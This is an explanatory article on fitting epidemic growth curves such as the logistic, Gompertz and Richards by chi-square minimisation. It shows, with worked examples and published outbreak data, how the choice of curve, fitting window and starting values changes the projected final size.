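# Fitting epidemic growth curves by chi-square, and how the fitting window changes the projection

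## The counts, the curve and the projection

Growth-curve fitting projects the size of an epidemic from the cases reported so far. The analyst chooses a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, adjusts it to fit the counts as closely as possible, and extends it beyond the last count. A common measure of closeness is chi-square, the sum of the squared differences between the counts and the curve, with each difference first divided by the likely error in the count. The most familiar of these curves is the logistic, which Pierre François Verhulst proposed in 1838 for the growth of human populations. Epidemiologists now fit it and related curves to outbreaks of Ebola, COVID-19, mpox and dengue.

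A spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, but the choices that come before it are difficult because curves that nearly match over the past of a growing epidemic can give very different projections.

### From case reports to a running total

The data usually come from a line list, a table with one row for each reported patient. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how health departments often reduce these lists to the number of cases per date. Plotting these counts as a histogram of new cases over time gives what the CDC, the US public health agency, calls an epidemic curve.

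The date of a case may be the day symptoms began or the day the health department received the report, and the two can be a week or more apart. Brouwer and colleagues recommend the onset date because it follows the disease more closely, and they drop the most recent days because many reports for those days have yet to arrive. The World Health Organization (WHO) records COVID-19 cases by date of report and corrects earlier weeks when better information comes in. It has not required daily figures since August 2023, so its main series is now weekly. The method works equally well with weeks in place of days.

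Daily new cases are the cases reported on one day. Cumulative cases, written C(t), are the running total of reported cases up to day t, so the new cases on day t are C(t) − C(t − 1). *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2020) points out that daily counts may fluctuate considerably while the totals are usually smooth. This smoothness makes it appealing to fit a curve to the totals, but it is partly an artefact of adding up, since every total carries forward the errors of the totals before it.

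Real totals are also revised, so subtracting one from another does not always give the number of new cases. Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the spring of 2026. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) tracked the outbreak through the 53 of 61 official situation reports they could obtain. Confirmed cases rose from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 on 14 July. Between 30 June and 14 July the total grew by 667, or nearly 48 a day, but officials were revising and reclassifying cases throughout, so the researchers did not treat every difference between two totals as new illness.

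### The S-shaped total of a single wave

Early in an outbreak, each infected person infects more than one other on average, and infections grow exponentially because new ones appear in proportion to those already there. This growth cannot last, because people who have recovered may be immune, governments impose control measures, and the public changes its behaviour. Daily new cases climb to a peak and then decline. The total number of cases rises fastest at that peak and more and more slowly afterwards, so its curve looks like a stretched letter S.

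Suppose, for example, that the total number of reported cases in an epidemic follows a logistic curve exactly, starting from 100 on day 0, with a growth rate of 0.2 per day and a final size of 10,000. The total on day t is then C(t) = 10,000 / (1 + 99e^(−0.2t)), where 99 is the ratio of the 9,900 cases still to come on day 0 to the 100 already reported.

| Day | Cumulative cases | New cases that day |
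|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 695 | 119 |
| 20 | 3,555 | 444 |
| 23 | 5,012 | 498 |
| 30 | 8,030 | 336 |
| 40 | 9,679 | 68 |

Three quantities describe this curve. The final size, K, is the total at which it levels off, here 10,000. K includes only reported cases, so if half the patients never see a doctor, the true size of the epidemic is well above K. In *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial for a software toolbox of the same name, Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) fit a growth curve to 32 weeks of US mpox reports from 2022 and estimate K at roughly 28,000 to 30,000 cases. The wave was largely over by the end of those 32 weeks, which makes K far easier to estimate than it is halfway up the curve.

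The growth rate, r, is the proportional increase per day early in the epidemic. Because growth compounds continuously, a rate of 0.2 increases the total by about 22 per cent from one day to the next and doubles it roughly every three and a half days. The proportional increase then shrinks as the curve bends, even while the number of new cases each day is still rising. In the Congolese outbreak, the total likewise grew by an average of about 9 per cent a day over the two months of reports, but by just under 3 per cent a day over the last fortnight, when it was still climbing by dozens of cases daily. Mwenebitu and colleagues warn that such a slowdown doesn't prove the outbreak is under control, since reporting delays and changes in testing can also slow the growth of the reported total.

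The turning point is the day when daily new cases peak and the cumulative curve stops steepening. In the made-up epidemic it comes at day 22.98, when the total passes 5,000. A logistic curve always turns at half its final size. Other S-shaped curves turn earlier or later, which explains much of the difference between them.

The early counts give little information about the later ones. An exponential curve with the same starting count and growth rate as the logistic curve gives 739 cases on day 10, while the logistic gives 695. On day 20 the figures are 5,460 and 3,555, and on day 40 they are about 298,000 and 9,679.

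A single logistic curve is S-shaped and describes only one wave. *Characterizing two outbreak waves of COVID-19 in Spain using phenomenological epidemic modelling* (López, Peinado and Ortiz, 2021) plots Spain's daily and cumulative counts for 2020 side by side. The total reached 255,547 by 21 June, when the lockdown ended, and daily cases stayed low for a while. Then a second wave carried the total to about 1.69 million by 3 December. A single logistic curve fitted in June would have levelled off around the first figure, and no adjustment of its parameters would have produced the second wave. *Integrated disease model considering mutation-induced infection waves with COVID-19 cases* models successive waves by adding a logistic term for each. This method describes waves that have already begun, but the counts from one wave can't be used to predict when the next will start.

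### Growth curves and compartmental models

A growth curve describes only the total. The main alternative, a compartmental model, divides the population into groups and calculates how people move between them. In the simplest version, the SIR model, everyone is susceptible (S), infectious (I) or recovered (R). With a population of N, a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ, the model gives βSI/N new infections and γI recoveries per day. The epidemic slows as S falls, because infectious people meet fewer people they can still infect. More elaborate versions add a group for people who are infected but not yet infectious, or separate groups for unreported and symptom-free infections.

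Growth in a logistic curve slows because of the factor 1 − C/K in its formula, which falls from nearly 1 to 0 as the total, C, approaches K. The factor is the same whether the cause is immunity, a lockdown or a shortage of test kits. In the special case where nobody ever recovers, the SIR equations reduce exactly to the logistic curve, with r equal to β and K equal to the whole population. Real epidemics usually end long before everyone is infected, so a fitted K is best treated as a property of the curve and its data, not as a direct estimate of the number of susceptible people. Authors also differ on where to draw the line between growth models and compartmental models. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) includes a modified compartmental model among its six "growth models".

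People use growth curves mostly because the curves need only dates and counts. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, lists three parameters for the logistic curve (r, K and the starting total) and four for the basic SIR model, but more realistic models can need far more. A model that separates the population into groups needs a transmission rate from each group to every group, including itself, so ten age groups can mean a hundred rates, most of them hard to measure. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, consider growth curves especially useful early in an outbreak, when data are scarce. The curves also help when the routes of infection are uncertain. *Data-driven estimation of the instantaneous reproduction number and growth rates*, a study of the 2022 mpox outbreak in Europe, makes this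 argument for diseases that can spread both between people and from animals.

The logistic curve is also faster to fit than the SIR model. It has an explicit formula, whereas a computer has to solve the SIR equations step by step for every trial set of parameters. The difference hardly matters for a single fit on a modern computer, but it does when an analyst repeats the fit thousands of times to gauge uncertainty. Brouwer and colleagues drew 10,000 parameter combinations for their exponential model but only 500 for their compartmental one because of the computing time.

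On a logistic curve, the rate of new cases plotted against the running total forms a parabola. The rate starts at zero, peaks when the total reaches half the final size, K, and returns to zero at K. *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) fits this parabola to the first part of an outbreak in Florida, estimates K from the point where the parabola returns to zero, and uses the corresponding logistic curve to predict the total for each of the next four weeks.

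A growth curve is simpler than a compartmental model, but it contains no transmission rate. An analyst therefore cannot lower that rate by a quarter and see what happens, as Brouwer and colleagues do with their compartmental model of COVID-19 in Michigan. A growth curve can also be less accurate. When Ma fitted several models to one simulated epidemic, the logistic curve gave steady estimates of the early growth rate as long as the data ended by the peak, while the SIR model gave steady estimates even from the whole epidemic. The test somewhat favored SIR, since the simulated data came from a closely related model. In a real epidemic, an analyst cannot be sure that the model has the right compartments.

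### Fitting window and horizon

The fitting window, also called the calibration period or training period, is the span of days whose counts the analyst uses to fit the curve. The horizon is the number of days the projection extends past the last fitted count. In the made-up epidemic, an analyst who works on day 20 and uses every count since day 0 has a window of days 0 to 20. A projection to day 30 then has a horizon of 10 days and should give a total of 8,030. A projection to day 40 has a horizon of 20 days and should give a total of 9,679. The analyst could also discard the first ten days and fit only days 10 to 20.

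For Michigan in the autumn of 2020, Brouwer and colleagues fitted an exponential model to the four weeks before 1 November, leaving out the last week of case counts because it was incomplete. They projected 6,600 reported cases a day two weeks ahead, with a 95 per cent range of 4,100 to 12,000, and regarded anything beyond two weeks as generally unreliable at that stage. They also distinguish a forecast, which predicts what will happen, from a projection, which works out what follows if present conditions persist. An extended growth curve is a projection in this sense, because it assumes that whatever has shaped the total so far will continue.

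If the counts were exact, the fitting window would hardly matter. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so the exact totals for days 0, 10 and 20 are enough to recover the final size of 10,000, even though day 20 comes before the turning point and only about a third of the cases have been reported by then. But if the day-20 count is 5 per cent too high, at 3,732 instead of 3,555, the curve through the same three days levels off near 12,200. If it is 5 per cent too low, the curve levels off near 8,350. A 5 per cent error in one count therefore changes the projected final size by about a fifth, and health departments' counts are rarely accurate to within 5 per cent.

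Anyone who fits a growth curve must therefore choose a curve, assign errors to the counts, and decide which days to include. The *GrowthPredict* toolbox requires all three choices in its settings file, as the growth model, the error structure and the calibration period. A forecast also needs a horizon. These choices can affect the projection more than the data do. From the same Congolese reports, Mwenebitu and colleagues derived totals for 14 January 2027 that range from about 2,435 to 10,839. The highest comes from continuing the recent increase of about 48 cases a day in a straight line. The S-shaped curves, which have a built-in ceiling, give much lower totals.

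## Choosing the growth curve

A growth curve's formula limits what it can project after the last count. Whatever the data, an exponential curve never levels off, and daily cases on a logistic curve fall after the peak exactly as fast as they rose before it. The seven curves below cover most published work. C₀ is the total on day 0, K is the final size, and r or b sets the pace of growth. The shape parameters p and a change the curve's form as well as its height and speed.

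| Curve | New cases per day, dC/dt | Running total, C(t) | Total at the turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | rC | C₀e^(rt) | none |
| Generalised growth | rC^p | [C₀^(1−p) + r(1−p)t]^(1/(1−p)) | none |
| Logistic | rC(1 − C/K) | K / [1 + (K/C₀ − 1)e^(−rt)] | K/2 |
| Gompertz | bC ln(K/C) | K exp[−ln(K/C₀)e^(−bt)] | K/e, about 0.37K |
| Richards | rC[1 − (C/K)^a] | K / [1 + ((K/C₀)^a − 1)e^(−rat)]^(1/a) | K/(1 + a)^(1/a) |
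| Generalised logistic | rC^p(1 − C/K) | no explicit formula in general | Kp/(1 + p) |
| Error function | K/(s√(2π)) × exp[−(t − t₀)²/(2s²)] | (K/2)[1 + erf((t − t₀)/(s√2))] | K/2 |

The first two curves describe only the rise in cases. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, took the second from demography. Its exponent p lies between 0 and 1. At p = 1 growth is exponential, at p = 1/2 daily cases rise linearly, and at p = 0 they stay constant. The generalised logistic curve adds a limit on total cases to the same formula.

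Benjamin Gompertz devised his curve in 1825 to describe human mortality. It differs from the logistic curve mainly in how soon growth slows. The proportional growth rate falls by the same amount with each added case on a logistic curve, and by the same amount with each doubling of the total on a Gompertz curve. If both curves start at 100 cases and end at 10,000, the logistic rate has dropped by only about 9 per cent when the total reaches 1,000, while the Gompertz rate has halved. Daily cases on the Gompertz curve therefore peak early, when the total is 37 per cent of its final size, and decline slowly afterwards.

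The Richards curve is the logistic when a = 1 and approaches the Gompertz as a shrinks towards zero, so values between 0 and 1 put the turning point between 37 and 50 per cent of K. Authors use the name for more than one formula. *Large-scale epidemiological modelling*, a study of mosquito-borne disease in Brazil, uses a mirror image of the version above, with a turning point between 50 and 63 per cent of the final size for the same range of shape parameters.

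With the error function, daily cases follow a bell curve centred on day t₀, with a width set by s. Daily cases peak when the total reaches half its final size, as with the logistic, but there is no exponential phase because the growth rate of daily cases falls by the same amount every day from the start.

### One rise, several endings

If daily cases peak when the total stands at 5,000, a logistic curve or an error function implies a final size of 10,000, a Gompertz curve implies about 13,600, and a generalised logistic curve with p = 1/2 implies 15,000. The counts up to that day may not show which curve is right.

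The disagreement can be far larger before the peak. The made-up logistic epidemic in the previous section has a final size of 10,000. A Gompertz curve through its totals for days 0, 10 and 20 stays within 4 per cent of the logistic between those days, a gap that ordinary reporting errors would hide. But the Gompertz curve gives a total of about 14,100 cases by day 30, compared with 8,030 for the logistic, and levels off near 22 million. The made-up epidemic grows almost exponentially at first, and a Gompertz curve can match that only if its final size is very large.

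Something similar happened with real counts in March 2020. In *Data analysis on Coronavirus spreading by macroscopic growth laws*, Castorina, Iorio and Lanteri (2020) fitted both curves to the running totals of four countries.

| Country | Final size, Gompertz | Final size, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| China | 83,728 ± 721 | 80,276 ± 481 |
| South Korea | 9,145 ± 78 | 8,506 ± 98 |
| Italy | 364,431 ± 16,385 | 119,238 ± 2,630 |
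| Singapore | 158 ± 7 | 119 ± 4 |

China's first wave was almost over, with 81,897 reported cases, so the logistic and Gompertz estimates differ by only 4 per cent. Italy was still near its peak, and its Gompertz estimate is three times the logistic one. That gap is about fifteen times the larger of the two quoted errors, because those errors include the uncertainty within each curve but not the uncertainty about which curve to use.

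The choice of curve mattered much less for projections a few days ahead. Fitted to Italian data up to 25 March, the Gompertz curve projected 87,890 cases for 27 March and the logistic curve projected 85,520. The reported figure was 86,498. For 30 March they projected 108,406 and 97,718, and the reported figure was 101,739. An exponential curve fitted to data up to 8 March had projected 1.1 million cases for 30 March.

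The best-fitting curve can also change during a wave. *How macroscopic laws describe complex dynamics* (Lanteri, Carco' and Castorina, 2020) found that China's total grew exponentially at first, then followed a Gompertz curve, and ended on a logistic one. South Korea went through the same three phases before its cases began to rise again, while Italy was still in the Gompertz phase in April. The paper identified these phases afterwards, by comparing curves with counts, and gives no way to predict when one will end. China also changed its rule for counting cases partway through, which produced a jump in the total. Castorina and colleagues suggest refitting every day until the parameters settle, which is sensible but helps little if someone needs a projection before then.

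### Growth slightly slower than exponential

Early in an outbreak, case counts don't yet show where growth will level off, and many analysts assume it is exponential. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. They simulated 500 outbreaks from the generalised-growth curve with p = 0.96, a growth rate of 0.4 per day and one initial case. They then fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days, about three generations of transmission, and projected the next 15.

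The forecasts soon rose well above the simulated outbreaks. Without random variation, these parameter values give a total of 217 cases on day 15 and about 18,000 on day 30. An exponential curve that starts at one case and passes through 217 on day 15 reaches about 47,000 on day 30, 2.6 times as many. Adding data by extending the fitted period from three generations to five moved the estimated growth rate further from 0.4, because the exponential curve assumes a constant rate while the actual rate kept falling.

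Real outbreaks often depart much further from exponential growth. Across 20 outbreaks, Viboud and colleagues estimated an average p of 0.61, with a range from 0.14 for Ebola in Bomi, Liberia, to 0.98 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco. They suggest that growth slows when people mostly meet the same few contacts, when the public becomes cautious, or when control measures start early. The estimates are often imprecise. For Ebola in Guéckédou, Guinea, the 95 per cent interval for p ran from 0.31 to 1.0, so the early counts were consistent with both exponential growth and much slower growth.

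*Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* found the same kind of error with renewal models, which calculate new infections from recent ones. In London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona, models forecast far too many cases before the peak if their growth slowed too little or not at all. A model whose growth slowed along an S-shaped curve fitted the case counts best in all five cities and their logarithms best in four.

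### Comparisons on past outbreaks

Bürger, Chowell and Lara-Díaz (2019), in *Comparative analysis of phenomenological growth models applied to epidemic outbreaks*, made one of the broadest comparisons, covering 37 outbreaks. Twenty-five were Ebola outbreaks, most of them in single districts of West Africa, and the others ranged from cholera in Aalborg, Denmark, in 1853 to Zika in Colombia in 2016. They fitted four curves to the new cases in each outbreak: the logistic, the Gompertz, and a generalised version of each that adds the exponent p. They compared the fits by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared residual.

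The generalised logistic curve had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 30 of the 37 outbreaks. Of the two simpler curves, the Gompertz came closer to the data than the logistic in 27 outbreaks, but either could be better by a wide margin. For the 1918 influenza in San Francisco, the logistic curve's error was 137 cases a day and the Gompertz curve's was 387. For Ebola in Port Loko, Sierra Leone, the logistic curve's error was 26 cases a week and the Gompertz curve's was 13.

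The generalised logistic includes the logistic as the case p = 1, so it cannot fit worse if the fitting works properly. In four outbreaks p came out at 1 and the extra parameter did not improve the fit. Bürger and colleagues fitted each outbreak as a whole, so their results show which curve describes a finished epidemic but are little help in judging which would have projected it best from halfway. Even when fitted to the whole outbreak, the two curves could give different final sizes. For Guéckédou, the logistic levelled off at 312 cases and the generalised logistic at 407.

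The Akaike information criterion (AIC) makes such comparisons fairer by penalizing each curve for the number of parameters it uses. It equals 2m − 2 ln L, where m is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed counts are under the fitted curve. The curve with the lowest AIC is preferred. If the errors in the counts are independent and normally distributed with known variances, AIC equals chi-square plus 2m, apart from a constant that is the same for every curve. An extra parameter then improves AIC only if it lowers chi-square by more than 2. For short series, analysts often use a corrected version, AICc, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

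AIC ranks only the candidate curves, all of which may be poor. It also compares them only by their fit to the days already counted. This is a serious limitation early in a wave, when the data contain no bend and a parameter that describes the bend cannot improve the fit enough to offset AIC's penalty for adding it.

In Italy's first wave, the best-scoring curve changed as days were added to the fit. *The COVID-19 Infection in Italy* (De Natale, Ricciardi and colleagues, 2020) applied AIC to the country's case total from 24 February 2020. At first the exponential scored best. From 12 March a cubic polynomial, which grows more slowly but also never levels off, scored better. After 25 March the logistic, which has a ceiling, overtook the cubic. The epidemic was slowing during those weeks, but testing was also erratic. Daily tests rose from 2,427 on 27 February to 26,336 on 21 March and fell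 to 17,066 two days later.

The preferred curve can differ between neighbouring countries too. Liu, Tang and Xiao (2015), in *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets*, fitted running totals from the West African Ebola epidemic up to 3 May 2015 and obtained these AIC values:

| Country | Logistic | Gompertz | Richards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1,991 | 3,427 | 1,998 |
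| Liberia | 6,308 | 6,547 | 2,559 |
| Sierra Leone | 15,432 | 6,251 | 5,400 |

The logistic curve scored best in Guinea, by a narrow margin, and worst in Sierra Leone. It also scored best for the three countries combined, giving a final size of 25,794 (95 per cent range 25,630 to 25,958). The reported total passed that final size within six weeks of the last fitted count and had reached 27,305 by 14 June.

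The Gompertz curve did worse here than in the 37-outbreak study, where it usually beat the logistic. One likely reason is that most of the outbreaks in that study were local, while Liu and colleagues fitted whole countries. A national total adds up local outbreaks that start at different times, so its curve may have a different shape from the local ones. A curve's fit to local outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that it will fit a country.

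### The cost of a shape parameter

A flexible curve such as the Richards lets the data set the turning point, but data from before the peak contain little information about it. De Natale and colleagues had this problem when they turned from cases to deaths, which they trusted more. A logistic curve fitted Italy's deaths well until 26 March, after which deaths stayed higher than it predicted. A Richards curve fitted reasonably well up to 30 March and projected over 50 per cent more deaths by the end of the wave. The researchers called the Richards curve very poorly constrained because the counts did not yet include the decline.

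The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo gives a more extreme example. Mwenebitu and colleagues compared four curves on 21 reported totals. Both AICc and a related criterion, BIC, ranked the Gompertz first, followed by the Richards, the logistic and the exponential. The Richards shape parameter was 0.01, the lowest value the researchers allowed, which makes the curve almost identical to a Gompertz. When they removed the limit, the parameter moved to about −0.66 and the fit improved. On a Richards curve of that shape, new cases peak when the total reaches a fifth of its final size. The projected final size rose above 24,000, compared with 2,073 cases confirmed at the time. The researchers concluded that the data could not determine the final size.

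The Gompertz curve was also a risky choice, despite its good score. When the researchers refitted it to the data available at four earlier dates, it projected too few cases for 14 July each time.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would allow only one value for it. It is practically identifiable if the available noisy counts are enough to estimate it closely. Liyanage and colleagues examined both kinds of identifiability for six models, including the Gompertz, Richards, generalised logistic and generalised Richards curves. The generalised Richards curve has both shape parameters, p and a.

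All six curves passed the structural test. For the generalised Richards curve, the analyst has to assume that a is positive, because perfect data determine the square of a but not its sign. A pass means that the formula has no built-in ambiguity, but real counts can still leave a parameter poorly determined, as the Congolese data did.

To test practical identifiability, the researchers added random errors to fitted curves, made 1,000 artificial data sets at each noise level, and refitted the curve to each one. They concluded that all the models tested this way were practically identifiable. There is reason to doubt this, because the simulated noise was probably far smaller than its label. With noise described as 20 per cent, the final size of the US mpox wave came out between 28,998 and 29,002 in 95 per cent of the Richards fits. Errors of 20 per cent in weekly counts that run into the thousands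 would spread the estimates over thousands of cases. A range of four cases is about what one would expect from errors of 0.2 of a case per week. The standard was also lenient, since at 20 per cent noise a parameter failed only if its average error exceeded 200 per cent. The test also used a nearly finished wave rather than one still rising.

The study's fits to real data show another drawback of extra parameters. The generalised Richards curve includes the Richards and generalised logistic curves as special cases, so its best fit must be at least as close as theirs. Yet its mean squared error for mpox was 22,044, against 7,692 for the Richards curve, and its error for Ebola was 5,666, against 1,932 for the generalised logistic. The search evidently failed to find the best parameters, a risk that grows with each parameter added.

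Liyanage and colleagues judged the generalised Richards curve the best for COVID-19 because it had the lowest AIC, 1,646 against 1,753 for the Gompertz. But its mean squared error was more than twice the Gompertz's, and a curve with more parameters and a larger error cannot have the lower AIC on the same data. The figures are consistent with the generalised Richards curve having been fitted to 90 counts and the others to 100. AIC values are comparable only when every curve is fitted to the same points.

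A cautious analyst can keep a shape parameter but should check how much the projected final size changes with it. If the projection varies as much as it did in the Congo, fixing the parameter will narrow the projected range without adding any knowledge about the epidemic.

### The renormalisation-group argument

Physicists have also arrived at the logistic curve through the renormalisation group, a set of methods for finding which details of a system still matter at larger and larger scales. In *Renormalisation Group Methods for Effective Epidemiological Models*, Hohenegger and Sannino (2024) start with people on a grid, where the chance of infection depends on the distance to those already infected. They then average over ever larger regions. In the limit, the dependence on distance reduces to a single number, the overall infection rate. This gives an SIR model without recovery, in which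 the total number of infections follows a logistic curve.

The derivation explains why a curve with few parameters might describe a large population. But it leaves out recovery, incubation, vaccination and other countermeasures, so it supports the S shape but does not give a realistic final size.

Researchers who use this approach assume a logistic-type equation and fit its parameters to the counts. Cacciapaglia, Hohenegger and Sannino (2021), in *Effective Mathematical Modelling of Health Passes during a Pandemic*, prefer it for long-range prediction because its simplest form has only two parameters and can describe an entire wave. The theory does not determine which curve to use. The original version, in *Renormalisation Group approach to pandemics as a time-dependent SIR model* (2020), applies the logistic equation to the logarithm of the total, with an exponent as another shape parameter.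 Other versions apply it to the total itself. According to *The field theoretical ABC of epidemic dynamics* (2021), researchers chose one or the other because it fit COVID-19 data better.

That choice affects the projection. With a final size of 10,000, new cases peak when the total reaches 5,000 if the total follows a logistic curve, and at about 4,100 if its logarithm does. *Evidence for complex fixed points in pandemic data* (2020) reports that in most countries COVID-19 did not level off as the simple equation implies. Cacciapaglia and colleagues describe periods of roughly steady new cases between waves, which require a further change to the equation. For a single wave in progress, the growth rate and final size still have to be estimated from the counts, with the same uncertainty as in any other logistic fit.

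## Minimising chi-square step by step

Once an analyst has chosen a curve, fitting it means finding the parameter values that make chi-square, written χ², as small as possible:

χ² = Σ [(yᵢ − C(tᵢ)) / σᵢ]²

Here yᵢ is the reported count for day tᵢ, C(tᵢ) is the value of the curve on that day, and σᵢ is the assumed standard deviation of the count. A count one standard deviation from the curve adds 1 to the sum, and a count three standard deviations away adds 9, so one large miss can outweigh several small ones.

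### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that the curve is right and that each count misses it by a random amount with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The probability density of the count yᵢ is then

exp[−(yᵢ − C(tᵢ))² / (2σᵢ²)] / (σᵢ√(2π))

If the errors are also independent of one another, the likelihood L of the whole set of counts is the product of these densities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

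−2 ln L = Σ [(yᵢ − C(tᵢ)) / σᵢ]² + Σ ln(2πσᵢ²)

The first sum is χ². The second does not depend on the curve's parameters, provided the analyst fixes the errors beforehand. The parameters that minimise χ² therefore make the observed counts most probable, as the principle of maximum likelihood requires.

Cowan and Lista (2025) derive χ² in the same way in *Statistics*, a chapter of a standard handbook for particle physicists. They note that when the errors are not Gaussian, minimising χ² and maximising the likelihood generally give different answers, but they still treat the χ² minimum as a legitimate estimate. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, conclude that χ² should not be used at all in that case. With case counts in the hundreds or more, the Gaussian assumption is usually less of a concern than the assumption of independence, because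 each running total includes the errors in earlier totals.

If every count has the same error σ, χ² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by σ², so the value of σ doesn't affect where the minimum falls. This special case is ordinary least squares, the default in most spreadsheets. On a running total, it gives a miss of 100 cases the same weight when the total is 700 as when it is 9,500. *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curves* (2020) avoids this problem by fitting the logarithm of a Gompertz curve to the logarithm of cumulative deaths, because ordinary least squares fits the early growth poorly. Equal errors in the logarithms correspond roughly to equal percentage errors in the counts.

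### A fit by hand

With one unknown, the calculation can be done by hand. This example reuses the made-up logistic epidemic, but now its growth rate (0.2 per day) and turning point (day 22.98) are known and its final size K is not. The curve is C(t) = K f(t), where f(t) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−0.2t)) is the fraction of the final size reached by day t. The health department reports totals of 720, 3,480, 8,200 and 9,500 on days 10, 20, 30 and 40, each with an error of 5 per cent.

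Setting the derivative of χ² with respect to K to zero gives

K = Σ(yᵢfᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(fᵢ²/σᵢ²)

The upper sum is 0.159363 and the lower sum is 0.0000158826, so K = 10,034.

| Day | Reported total, y | Error, σ | Fraction, f | y/f | Fitted total | Residual/σ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 36 | 0.0695 | 10,367 | 697 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 3,480 | 174 | 0.3555 | 9,790 | 3,567 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
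| 30 | 8,200 | 410 | 0.8030 | 10,212 | 8,057 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 9,500 | 475 | 0.9679 | 9,816 | 9,711 | −0.44 | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to χ² = 0.98. Each total gives an estimate, y/f, of the final size K, and the formula averages the four estimates with weights f²/σ². Because the errors are all 5 per cent, the weights are nearly equal, and the first total gets 23 per cent of the weight. With ordinary least squares it would get only 0.3 per cent, and K would be 9,965.

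The error in K is 1/√0.0000158826, or 251. For any other value of K,

χ² = 0.98 + [(K − 10,034) / 251]²

Raising K to 10,285 or lowering it to 9,783 therefore increases χ² by exactly 1, to 1.98. Moving K twice as far increases χ² by 4. Cowan and Lista give the general rule that a rise of 1 above the minimum marks one standard error. The rule holds only approximately when the curve is nonlinear in its parameters. The standard error of 251 assumes that the growth rate and turning point are known. Estimating them from the same four totals would roughly double the error in K.

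### Searching with several unknowns

The hand calculation finds the minimum directly because χ² is a parabola in K. Gavin (2024) explains in *The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least squares curve-fitting problems* that one matrix equation gives the minimum whenever a model is linear in its coefficients. A logistic curve is not linear in its growth rate or turning point, so a computer has to start from a guess and improve it.

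The usual method is the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which Levenberg proposed in 1944 and Marquardt developed in 1963. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) uses it on running totals of infections, and *Place of Occurrence of COVID-19 Deaths in the UK* (2021) uses it on deaths. At each stage it finds a step d, a set of changes to the parameters, by solving

(JᵀJ + μD) d = Jᵀρ

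The vector ρ holds the residuals, each divided by its error. The matrix J has a row for each count and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the change in the curve on that day, in units of that day's error, per unit change in that parameter. The number μ is the damping. The matrix D is the identity in Levenberg's version and the diagonal of JᵀJ in Marquardt's.

*Investigation of Algorithms for Highly Nonlinear Model Fitting on Big Datasets* (2017) describes how damping changes the step. With almost no damping, the step goes straight to where the minimum would be if the curve were linear in its parameters, which works well close to the true minimum. With heavy damping, the program takes a short step in the direction in which χ² falls fastest, which is safer far from the minimum. After each step, the program compares the actual fall in χ² with the linear approximation's prediction. If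 they agree well, it reduces the damping, as *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) explains. If χ² has risen, it discards the step, increases the damping and tries again.

The hand-worked fit shows the effect of damping when it starts at K = 9,000, where χ² is 18.0, and uses Marquardt's version with μ = 1. The undamped step would be 1,034, but damping halves it, so K rises to 9,517 and χ² falls to 5.2. Cutting μ to 0.1 takes K to 9,987 and χ² to 1.02. With μ at 0.01, the next step takes K to 10,033, one case short of the minimum.

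### Starting values

A search that begins far from the answer may never reach it. For a logistic curve, three equally spaced totals C₀, C₁ and C₂ give a good starting value for the final size:

K = [2C₀C₁C₂ − C₁²(C₀ + C₂)] / (C₀C₂ − C₁²)

The formula works because, on a logistic curve, the difference 1/C − 1/K shrinks by the same factor over each equal interval. The square of the middle difference therefore equals the product of the other two, and solving for K gives the formula.

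In the made-up epidemic, the totals on days 0, 15 and 30 are 100, 1,686.65 and 8,029.57. The numerator is about −20.42 billion and the denominator about −2.042 million, which gives the correct K = 10,000. The difference 1/C − 1/K shrinks by a factor of 20.09, or e³, over the first 15 days, so the growth rate is 3/15 = 0.2.

Milan Batista applied this formula to the first, middle and last totals in a MATLAB program that many people ran on COVID-19 data in early 2020. It gives only a starting point because it ignores every other count and does not correct for noise. On days 0, 10 and 20 the true totals are 100, 695 and 3,555. If the middle total were reported as 590, about 15 per cent too low, growth would appear slightly faster than exponential and the formula would give a final size of about −116,000. Batista warns in *fitVirus* that the fit may fail to converge if the first guess is poor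 or there are few data, and he rules out using the method in the early stages of an epidemic.

### Stopping, bounds and false minima

A fitting program also needs a stopping rule. *LEVMARQ*, a MATLAB version of a widely used textbook routine, has a stopping threshold, a maximum number of iterations and a limit on how many times the same χ² may recur. Some analysts instead stop once χ² divided by its degrees of freedom is close to 1, a practice that Andrae and colleagues criticise. Under this rule, a search that increases K from below in the hand-worked fit would stop at K = 9,677, where χ² is 3, 357 cases short of the minimum.

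Many programs let the analyst set bounds, such as a final size no smaller than the cases already reported. *Analytical parameter estimation of the SIR epidemic model* (2020) used a bounded search on smoothed data from Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany and Bulgaria. Bounds exclude impossible values, but an estimate that ends up on a bound, as the Richards shape parameter did for the 2026 Congolese outbreak, mostly reflects the analyst's choice of bound. χ² may still be falling at that point, so the usual rule for estimating the error from χ² no longer applies.

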